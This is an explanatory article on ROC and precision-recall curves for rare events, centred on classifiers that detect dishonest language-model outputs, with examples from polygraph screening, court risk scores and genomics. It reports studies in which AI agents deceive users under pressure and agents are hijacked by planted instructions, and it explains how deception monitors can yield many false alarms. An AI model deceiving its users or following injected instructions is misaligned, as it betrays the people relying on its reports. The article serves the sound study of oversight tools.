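# ROC Curves and Precision-Recall Curves for Classifiers of Rare Events, with Honesty Classifiers as the Main Case

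## Scores, thresholds and the two curves

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves and precision-recall (PR) curves both plot how well a classifier separates two kinds of cases. They cover every setting of the classifier, from one so strict that it flags nothing to one so loose that it flags everything. Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War for detecting enemy objects, and researchers in psychology, medicine and machine learning later adopted it. Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the relevant documents are usually a tiny part of the collection.

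The choice between ROC and precision-recall curves matters most when the event to be detected is rare, as with fraud, uncommon diseases or dishonest outputs from a language model. An honesty classifier is any method that scores a language model's output for dishonesty, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence that the output is dishonest. An operator picks a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. "Positive" means dishonest and "negative" means honest, just as a positive medical test indicates disease.

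Researchers define "dishonest" differently. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model itself believes to be false. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. It counts an agent's report as deceptive if the report materially misleads the user, judged against the record of what the agent saw and did, regardless of what the agent believed or intended. Under either definition, someone has to label the outputs before a classifier can be graded, and those labels are unreliable. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), about a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed the candidate lies.

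### Three forms of honesty classifier

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. A transcript judge is a second language model that reads the conversation and grades how likely it is that the first model lied. A follow-up-question classifier scores the model's answers to further questions asked after the suspect statement.

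The simplest probe is a logistic regression. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write it as

P(dishonest | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a learned offset, and σ a function that squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Their default threshold is 0.5. Activations arise at every token (a word or part of a word), so the designer must also decide how to pool many token scores into one. Zhang and colleagues take the highest token score in a whole trajectory, meaning one complete run of an agent. Under that rule a single odd token is enough to raise an alarm. Averaging over the tokens of a reply is a common alternative.

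Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced the follow-up-question form in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They wrote 48 fixed yes/no questions, none tailored to the particular lie and some deliberately ambiguous. After a suspect statement, they asked one question, recorded the answer, reset the conversation to just after the statement, and asked the next. A logistic regression then converted the answers into a probability that the statement was a lie. The method doesn't require access to activations or knowledge of the true answer.

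*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses all three forms. Its transcript judge graded each conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers chose by rule of thumb to flag grades of 8 or more. For the probes and the follow-up-question classifier, they set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of completions from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They also built a hybrid, in which they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and ran a probe on the activations at its yes-or-no answer.

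### The four outcomes

Once the threshold is in place, every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Dishonest output | Honest output |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN), a miss | True negative (TN) |

Four ratios follow from the counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of dishonest outputs that the classifier flags. Papers also call it the true-positive rate (TPR).
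- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of honest outputs that the classifier flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged outputs that are dishonest.
- Prevalence (π) = (TP + FN) / all outputs, the share of outputs that are dishonest. Another name is the base rate.

Recall and precision are easy to mix up because both have true positives in the numerator. AEI, an American think tank, cites figures from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's published document on the model's testing. OpenAI's monitor of the model's written reasoning had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%, so 84% of the deceptive cases set off the monitor and 19% of its alarms were false. The FPR could be far smaller than 19%, because it is a share of all honest cases rather than a share of alarms.

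Prevalence is a property of the outputs, not the classifier, and it varies widely. Zhang and colleagues built tasks to put agents under pressure. Among runs with a clear verdict, an automated judge found deception in 24.84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and in none of Claude Opus 5's 472. In other studies the experimenters choose the prevalence. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, tested their fine-tuned detectors on equal numbers of lies and truths.

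Accuracy, the most familiar score, is the share of outputs that the classifier gets right, or (TP + TN) / all outputs. It is close to useless when positives are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are dishonest. A classifier that never flags anything is right 9,990 times, so its accuracy is 99.9%, but it catches none of the dishonest outputs. A classifier that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 20 honest outputs is right 9,980 times. Its accuracy is lower, at 99.8%, though it is plainly more useful.

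One fix is balanced accuracy, which Cooney and colleagues report throughout. It is the mean of recall and the true-negative rate (1 − FPR), so the two classes count equally however many outputs each contains. A rule that never flags anything scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Balanced accuracy still describes only one threshold.

### One ranked list, two curves

Each threshold gives one operating point, a pair of recall and FPR, and a curve shows all of these points at once. Suppose a classifier scores ten outputs, two of them dishonest. From highest score to lowest, the outputs are honest, dishonest, honest, honest, honest, dishonest, and then four honest. Lowering the threshold past one output at a time gives the following table.

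| Outputs flagged | Newly flagged output | TP | FP | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | dishonest | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 3 | honest | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | honest | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 5 | honest | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | dishonest | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 7 | honest | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.29 |
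| 8 | honest | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | honest | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.22 |
| 10 | honest | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The ROC curve plots recall (vertical) against FPR (horizontal). It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing. Each of the two dishonest outputs moves the curve up by 1/2 when flagged, and each of the eight honest outputs moves it right by 1/8. A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up and then straight across. This classifier's curve goes one step right, one up, three right, one up, and four right.

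The area under the curve, ROC AUC (papers also write AUROC), can be read off the steps. Every honest output adds a vertical strip of width 1/8, and the height of the strip is the recall at that moment, which is the share of dishonest outputs that rank above the honest one. The top honest output has no dishonest output above it, so its strip has height 0. The next three have one of the two above them, for a height of 1/2 each. The last four have both, for a height of 1. The area is therefore

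1/8 × (0 + 3 × 1/2 + 4 × 1) = 5.5/8 = 0.6875.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Two dishonest and eight honest outputs make 16 pairs. The dishonest output in second place outscores seven honest ones, and the one in sixth place outscores four. The dishonest output therefore scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which is 0.6875, or 0.69. For any list, ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest output scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Wang and colleagues asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not and got an average ROC AUC of 0.82 over five test settings. On average, a random lie scored higher than a random honest statement in about 82 of 100 pairs.

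The PR curve comes from the same table, with precision on the vertical axis and recall on the horizontal. It is a more jagged thing. Precision jumps whenever the threshold passes a dishonest output (from 0 to 0.50, and later from 0.20 to 0.33) and sags with every honest one in between. The usual estimate of the area under it, PR AUC, is average precision. Papers also write AUPRC for the area. To compute average precision, take the precision at each point where recall rises and weight it by the size of the rise:

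AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

where Rₖ and Pₖ are recall and precision after the top k outputs. Here recall rises twice, by 1/2 each time, at precisions of 1/2 and 1/3. The average precision is 5/12, or 0.42. The four honest outputs at the bottom of the list have no effect on it, since recall has already reached 1 by then, whereas they supply most of the area under the ROC curve.

Neither area depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Hopkins and colleagues report ROC AUC instead of accuracy for this reason, because a detector can rank outputs well and still look poor if its scores run too high or too low for the chosen threshold. The results of Moustafa and colleagues show that recall at a fixed threshold can be a poor guide to how well a probe ranks outputs. In one of their tests, a model picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the context is harmful. A probe that scores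 activations along the line from the average honest output to the average dishonest one had a ROC AUC of 0.62, somewhat better than chance, but its recall at the fixed threshold was 0.00. A logistic regression on a deeper layer had a recall of 0.76 but a ROC AUC of 0.31, so it tended to score the honest answers higher than the lies. Recall alone is hard to interpret because a classifier can reach any recall by flagging enough outputs.

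### Chance levels and prevalence

A classifier that assigns scores at random flags, on average, the same share of dishonest and honest outputs at every threshold. Recall then equals FPR, so the ROC curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the area under it is 0.5. The flagged outputs are a random sample of all outputs, so precision equals the prevalence at every threshold. The PR curve is therefore a flat line at that height, and the area under it is also the prevalence, which is 0.2 for the ten outputs above and 0.001 when one output in a thousand is dishonest.

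An average precision of 0.42 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the prevalence. It is worse than chance on a test set that is half lies, and 420 times the chance level on a set with one lie in a thousand. The rule that chance equals prevalence holds for long lists but not for short ones. Over all 45 possible orders of two dishonest and eight honest outputs, the mean average precision is 0.37, although the prevalence is 0.2, so the 0.42 in the example is barely better than chance. The mean ROC AUC over the same 45 orders is exactly 0.5.

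The chance levels differ because only some of the quantities depend on prevalence. Suppose we duplicate every honest output in the list, so that there are now 16 honest outputs and still two dishonest ones. The threshold stays just below the higher-scoring dishonest output.

| Quantity | Ten outputs | Honest outputs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.125 | 0.125 |
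| ROC AUC | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average precision | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Recall is calculated only from dishonest outputs and FPR only from honest ones, so duplicating every output in one class changes neither. It also doesn't change any metric built from these two rates, such as the ROC curve, ROC AUC and balanced accuracy. Precision does change, because its denominator counts both flagged lies and flagged truths, and adding truths produces more false alarms for the same number of caught lies. The PR curve and average precision also fall, and the drop can be steep when lies are very rare. Accuracy went up, although the classifier had not changed. The 81% precision of OpenAI's monitor likewise depends on the mix of deceptive and honest reasoning on which OpenAI measured it.

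Recall and FPR stay the same when the share of honest outputs changes, provided the kind of honest output does not change, as with exact copies. A threshold that flags 1% of honest replies to everyday instructions may flag a higher or lower percentage of an agent's honest reports about a failed payment, because the classifier may well score those reports differently.

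## How a high ROC AUC can go with very low precision

Precision depends on recall, the FPR and the prevalence. Take N outputs, of which a share π are dishonest. The classifier flags a share TPR of the π·N dishonest outputs, which makes π·N·TPR true positives. It also flags a share FPR of the (1 − π)·N honest outputs, which makes (1 − π)·N·FPR false alarms. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of flags, and N cancels:

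precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For the ten outputs listed above, with a prevalence of 0.2, a recall of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.125, the formula gives a precision of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.50, which matches the list.

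When lies are rare, recall applies to few outputs and the FPR applies to nearly all of them, so a classifier with high recall and a low FPR can easily flag more honest outputs than lies.

### The odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the true positives by the false alarms, instead of by all flags, gives the odds that a flag is right:

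precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The term π / (1 − π) is the prior odds, the odds that an output is dishonest before anyone looks at its score. TPR / FPR is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a dishonest output than an honest one. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* gives the same relation by writing precision as TPR / (TPR + FPR/r), where r is the number of positives per negative, which equals the prior odds.

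A precision of 50% means the odds that a flag is right are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must equal the reciprocal of the prior odds.

| Prevalence | Prior odds | TPR/FPR needed for 50% precision | Highest FPR allowed if recall is 50% | Highest FPR allowed if recall is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 9 | 5.6% | 11% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 | 0.51% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 999 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

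A precision of 90% needs a likelihood ratio nine times as high in each row. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio, whereas cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% at the same recall multiplies it by 100. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, even a classifier that catches every lie needs an FPR of about 0.1% or lower for half its flags to be right.

### One detector at four thresholds

Suppose an honesty classifier has a ROC AUC of 0.95, and its scores follow two normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, one for honest outputs and one for dishonest outputs. We measure scores in standard deviations from the honest mean, and d is the distance between the two means.

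The value of d follows from the AUC, which is the probability that a random dishonest output outscores a random honest one. The difference between two such scores is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

ROC AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, d is 1.645 × √2, or 2.33.

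A threshold that flags 1% of honest outputs is 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean. This also happens to be the mean of the dishonest scores, so half of the dishonest outputs score above it and recall is 50%. In general, recall at threshold t is Φ(d − t).

Suppose the classifier scores 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are dishonest and 999,000 are honest. At the threshold with a 1% false positive rate, it flags 500 of the dishonest outputs and 9,990 of the honest ones, so its precision is 500 / 10,490, or 4.8%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

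| FPR | Threshold (SDs above honest mean) | Recall | Lies caught | False alarms | TPR/FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 85% | 852 | 99,900 | 8.5 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22% | 222 | 999 | 222 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 8% | 82 | 100 | 818 | 45% |

Each step to a stricter threshold in the table cuts false alarms tenfold and recall by a smaller factor, so precision rises. Even at the strictest threshold, though, more than half of the flags are still wrong, and the classifier misses 918 of the 1,000 lies. A precision of 50% would require a slightly stricter threshold, which would lower recall to about 7%.

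On a balanced test set of 500,000 dishonest and 500,000 honest outputs, the same classifier at the 1% threshold catches 250,000 lies and raises 5,000 false alarms, so its precision is 98%. The only difference is the prior odds of dishonesty, which are 1 to 1 here and 1 to 999 in the table.

With an AUC of 0.95, a lie has on average 5% of the 999,000 honest outputs ranked above it, or about 50,000. Half of the lies have fewer than 10,000 honest outputs above them, but even 10,000 is a lot for a reviewer to read through when looking for 1,000 lies.

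The AUC is also insensitive to the part of the curve that matters here, FPRs below 0.1%, which takes up a thousandth of the horizontal axis. If the classifier caught no lies in that range, its AUC would fall by less than 0.0003. So classifiers with equal AUCs can have very different recall at these FPRs. Under the normal model, a classifier would need an AUC of about 0.99 to reach 50% recall at 50% precision at this prevalence, and about 0.998 to reach 80% recall at the same precision. Real scores may not be normally distributed, so these recalls are illustrative, but the precision formula holds for any distribution.

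### Restating precision for another prevalence

Anyone who knows a classifier's recall and FPR can calculate its precision at any prevalence without building a new test set. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale. For their example, a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%, the formula gives a precision of 86% when one case in a hundred is positive, 38% at one in a thousand and 6% at one in ten thousand. Each curve describes a single threshold, so showing precision at different thresholds requires several curves.

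The correction matters because researchers rarely test a classifier at the prevalence expected in deployment. According to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), they often keep every example of the rare class and discard most of the common one. This makes the measured precision too high. Matching the real prevalence may be impractical, since a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would require about 10,000 labelled healthy cases for every sick one.

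A published precision figure is hard to convert into other measures, such as an FPR, unless the prevalence is also reported. OpenAI's monitor of GPT-5's reasoning, for example, had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Those figures would imply an FPR of about 20% if half of the cases had been deceptive, but about 0.2% if one case in a hundred had been.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies the arithmetic to fraudsters who impersonate someone in a video or voice call. Its hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. When 1% of calls are attacks, 47.6% of the interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% when 0.1% of calls are attacks, and to 0.9% when 0.01% are. If the defence interrupted only 0.1% of legitimate calls, the share would be 47.4% when 0.1% of calls are attacks, because a tenfold cut in the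 FPR offsets a tenfold fall in the prior odds. Ho and colleagues also point out that an operator can raise the effective base rate by running the extra checks only at high-value decisions, such as large transfers.

Measured detectors show the same pattern. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies classifiers that detect when an agent is following instructions an attacker planted in material it reads. One detector, a logistic regression on the agent's tool calls and behaviour, had a ROC AUC of 0.879. With its threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, its precision at an attack rate of 2% was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

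Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 4. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the same detector would have a precision of about 80% if half of the runs were attacks, and 0.4% if one in a thousand were. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. Precision can also be low when the AUC is higher. AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, had an AUC of 0.930 on a different benchmark, but its own decision rule would have a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate.

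All of these restatements hold the likelihood ratio fixed, which requires the same kind of negatives throughout. Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of hard negatives (harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks) while holding the attack rate at 2%. The logistic regression's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117, which corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 2 to about 6.5. Changing the mix of harmless runs was therefore enough to produce a threefold difference in the likelihood ratio.

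### The polygraph and the ten spies

The best-known human case is the polygraph. The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests to screen employees for spying and sabotage, and a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence. Its report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), includes a table for a hypothetical 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The table assumes an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90. The committee calculated the index with the same model as in the example above, two normal distributions with equal spread.

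| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who does. A note in the report gives at least 1,664 false alarms, not 1,598, for the same test accuracy and 80% detection rate. With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee warned against taking its numbers literally, though it thought their orders of magnitude would stay the same under any plausible change of model.

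An index of 0.90 is higher than the medians the National Research Council found, which were 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets and 0.89 across seven field datasets. The council judged that even this range of results probably overstated real accuracy. Nearly all of the studies tested people about a specific incident, such as a mock theft. Screening questions are vaguer, so the council expected accuracy in screening to be lower still.

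The same test has much higher precision on criminal suspects. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold, compared with between 0.5% and 5% of the employees who fail. The National Research Council therefore warned against using the polygraph's success in criminal investigations to justify using it for screening.

To compare the influence of accuracy and base rate, the committee used a "false positive index", the number of false alarms for each deceptive person the test catches. With the threshold set to catch 80% of deceptive people, the National Research Council gives these values:

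| Base rate of deception | ROC AUC 0.60 | ROC AUC 0.70 | ROC AUC 0.80 | ROC AUC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 741 | 634 | 452 | 208 |
| 1% | 73 | 63 | 45 | 21 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

Moving across the top row, from a poor test to a good one, cuts the false alarms per detection by a factor of less than four, while moving down a column, to higher base rates, cuts them about a thousandfold. The committee concluded that the base rate matters far more than accuracy. This is true for the accuracies in the table, but not in general. Under the same model, a test with an AUC of 0.99 would raise about 9 false alarms per detection at the lowest base rate, compared with 208 for a test with an AUC of 0.90. But a century of research gave the committee little reason to expect a polygraph test to reach 0.99.

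The committee called the trade-off "an unacceptable choice" for screening the department's employees. It acknowledged that polygraphs might deter spies or prompt confessions, but advised any agencies that used them to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, and the committee found no such test to follow the polygraph.

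### The likelihood ratio wall

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the odds form into a requirement. The subject is the risk scores that US courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial, and the rare event is an arrest for a violent felony during that period. For a precision of at least α, a flag must satisfy

TPR / FPR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

In most jurisdictions, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are rearrested for violence. At a rate of 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

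The estimate is based partly on public data from Broward County, Florida, for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. COMPAS flagged as "high risk" 39.6% of the defendants who went on to commit a violent offence and 9.2% of the others, so its true positive rate was 4.3 times its false positive rate. Precision reached 47% because the data defined violent reoffending broadly, so that 17.3% of defendants counted as positive. If the ratio stayed at 4.3, Pollanen projects that precision would be 18% at a base rate of 5% and 8% at a base rate of 2%.

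Recalibration, a common remedy for misleading scores, rescales them so that, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positive. Pollanen proves that this can't help a threshold-based flag. A strictly increasing rescaling keeps everyone in the same order, so each old threshold has a new one that flags exactly the same people, and the likelihood ratio stays the same.

Pollanen also tabulates approximate precision for tools with a ROC AUC of 0.70, giving about 70% when half of the cases are positive, 25% when a tenth are and 10% when 3% are. Precision does fall as positive cases become rarer, but these figures imply likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6, so they can't all describe the same classifier at the same threshold. If the ratio stayed at 2.3, precision would be about 21% when a tenth of the cases are positive and 7% when 3% are. An AUC doesn't determine precision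 even when the prevalence is known, because precision also depends on the threshold and on the shape of the ROC curve near it.

For the same reason, the "wall" is not an absolute limit on a tool. A stricter threshold usually raises the likelihood ratio, as it did for the hypothetical honesty classifier, but it lowers recall. For weak tools, recall falls too far. The Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool, had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for violent reoffending in a statewide study. Pollanen notes that a precision above 50% at a 3% base rate would require a cutoff so extreme that the tool would miss most actual positives. Under the normal model, with an AUC of 0.65, recall at that precision would be around one in a billion. The normal model is unreliable that far into the tail, but a court plainly couldn't use such a threshold.

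### Agreement on the arithmetic

None of these authors disputes the formula, but they differ over which measure a researcher should prioritize. Pollanen wants precision and the likelihood ratio at the threshold in use, and Ho and colleagues want precision over a plausible range of base rates. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* favours the ROC curve, with a discussion of the class ratio, when a test set can't match the real ratio. Abbasi and colleagues report ROC AUC beside an average precision that they recompute for each attack rate.

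Moustafa and colleagues use ROC AUC as their primary metric because they want to know how well a model's activations separate lies from truths, whatever the threshold. They accept that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false positives or tuning for precision, and leave that to later studies. Given the prevalence, a reader can calculate precision at every threshold from the full ROC curve, but not from the AUC alone.

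## The case for the precision-recall curve

Advocates of the PR curve want precision on an axis because people who act on flags need to know what fraction of them are correct. The ROC plot doesn't show this directly. Its horizontal axis is the FPR, whose denominator consists mostly of honest outputs that the classifier didn't flag. An investigator spends time on every false alarm but none on those unflagged outputs.

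The hypothetical detector above, with a ROC AUC of 0.95, catches half of the lies at a 1% FPR. Its point on the ROC plot is close to the left edge and halfway up, which looks good. If one output in a thousand is a lie, the same threshold has a precision of 4.8%, close to the bottom of the PR plot. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) explains why the two plots look so different. When negatives far outnumber positives, thousands of extra false alarms barely change the FPR, because it divides them by the total number of negatives. Precision falls sharply because it compares those false alarms with the true positives.

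Recent papers make the same point. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that ROC AUC favours neither class but does not reflect the absolute number of errors. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC AUC for uses where the proportion of false positives must stay under control. Its own measure is based on the highest recall a classifier can reach while the share of false flags stays below a limit.

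### One ROC curve, two workloads

The most direct demonstration is a simulation by Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They drew random scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, repeated this 1,000 times, and plotted the median curves. Their five classifiers ranged from random to perfect, and two had the same ROC AUC of 0.8.

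The first of these two had "poor early retrieval" because its negatives were spread evenly over the range of scores, so many ranked near the top. The second had "good early retrieval" because its negatives clustered at low scores, leaving mostly positives at the top of the list. The score distributions give exact ROC curves. Recall is 1 − (1 − FPR)⁴ for the first and the fourth root of the FPR for the second. The other figures in the table follow from these formulas.

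| | Poor early retrieval | Good early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 4% | 32% |
| FPR at 50% recall | 16% | 6% |
| Precision at 50% recall, 1,000 negatives | 76% | 89% |
| Precision at 50% recall, 10,000 negatives | 24% | 44% |

To catch 500 positives, the first classifier raises about 160 false alarms in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Its ROC curve is the same for both sets, but its PR curve is lower for the imbalanced one.

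That drop follows from the definitions, so the comparison between the two classifiers is more informative. Their ROC AUCs are equal, but in both datasets PR AUC is higher for the one with good early retrieval. As Saito and Rehmsmeier acknowledge, the left end of the ROC plot shows the same advantage, so this result is a stronger argument against the area under the ROC curve than against the curve itself.

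Saito and Rehmsmeier then reanalysed a published study of MiRFinder, a program that searches genomes for genes for microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. They scored MiRFinder and four other tools on two test sets. The first, from the original study, had 819 real genes and 11,060 decoys made by shuffling real sequences. The second, from the genome of the worm *C. elegans*, had 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates.

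| Tool | ROC AUC, original set | ROC AUC, worm set | PR AUC, original set | PR AUC, worm set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.008 |

On the worm set, RNAmicro has the highest ROC AUC, but MiRFinder's PR AUC is about twice RNAmicro's. MiRFinder can reach a precision and recall of about 25% each, at which point it finds roughly 28 of the 111 genes and raises about 83 false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe the precision of the other four tools as close to a random classifier's. That precision is very low in absolute terms, though RNAmicro's PR AUC is still more than six times the chance level.

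Between the test sets, the prior odds fell ninefold and the negatives changed from shuffled sequences to real genomic ones. The change in negatives affects ROC AUC, and MiRFinder's fell from 0.992 to 0.772. RNAmicro's results isolate the effect of prevalence better, because its ROC AUC rose slightly while its PR AUC fell by a factor of ten.

To see which plots researchers used, Saito and Rehmsmeier searched the medical database PubMed for genome-wide studies that used support vector machines, a common type of classifier. Of the 58 articles, 33 used two-class classifiers on large imbalanced datasets. Twenty-two of those 33 used ROC analysis, and four used PR curves, three of which also used ROC analysis. The other ten reported only single-threshold measures. The search covered one narrow field up to May 2013, so it is evidence only of common practice in that field at the time. It doesn't show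 how many of the studies would have reached different conclusions with a PR curve.

### Agreement with precision, and statistical power

In *The precision-recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) simulated a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease, in groups of different sizes. When half of the patients had the disease, ROC AUC and PR AUC both had correlations above 0.95 with the biomarker's precision. At a prevalence of 1%, they found ROC AUCs above 0.9 alongside precisions and PR AUCs below 0.2. The correlation with precision was also higher for PR AUC (0.995) than for ROC AUC (0.724). They recommend PR AUC for uncommon and rare diseases.

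The 0.995 is unsurprising because PR AUC is an average of precision. The 0.724 is more useful because it shows that a researcher who picks a biomarker by ROC AUC can easily pick one with worse precision.

Statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real difference between two classifiers, gives PR AUC at most a small advantage over ROC AUC. *Comparison of two classifiers when the data sets are imbalanced* (Sahiner, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that PR AUC can have slightly more power when positives are rare and the classifiers separate the classes well. ROC AUC had slightly more power when the data were more balanced or the separation was low or moderate.

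### When the two areas disagree

Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed dataset, every ROC point with a recall above zero corresponds to exactly one PR point. The ROC point determines the numbers of true and false positives, and those two numbers determine precision.

One curve dominates another if it is at least as high at every point. Suppose classifier A's curve dominates classifier B's on the ROC plot. At any given recall, both classifiers catch the same number of positives, and A's FPR is no higher than B's, so A raises no more false alarms and its precision is at least as high. A's curve therefore also dominates on the PR plot. The same argument works in reverse, so the area under the ROC curve and the area under the PR curve can rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross.

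*Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) observes that, in practice, two ROC curves cross more often than one dominates the other, and that when they cross, the better algorithm depends on the highest tolerable FPR. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. In 29% of the tasks, the model with the highest ROC AUC was not the one with the highest PR AUC.

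Davis and Goadrich give an extreme example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.813 | 0.875 |
| PR AUC | 0.514 | 0.038 |

*When to consult precision-recall curves* (Cook and Ramadas, 2020) redraws the example as a ranked list. Classifier 1 puts half of the 20 positives at the top, with no negatives among them, but ranks some of the others far down. Classifier 2 puts all 20 in roughly the top 500, mixed with hundreds of negatives. Classifier 1 is better for a reviewer with time for 100 cases, and classifier 2 is better for one who must find every positive and has time to read 500. PR AUC is the better guide only for the first reviewer.

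Cook and Ramadas found a similar conflict between two accounting scores that predict corporate fraud. The M score has the better ROC curve, but the F score has a lower false-positive rate among the companies it ranks as most at risk, as the PR plot shows. A regulator with few investigators would probably start with those companies.

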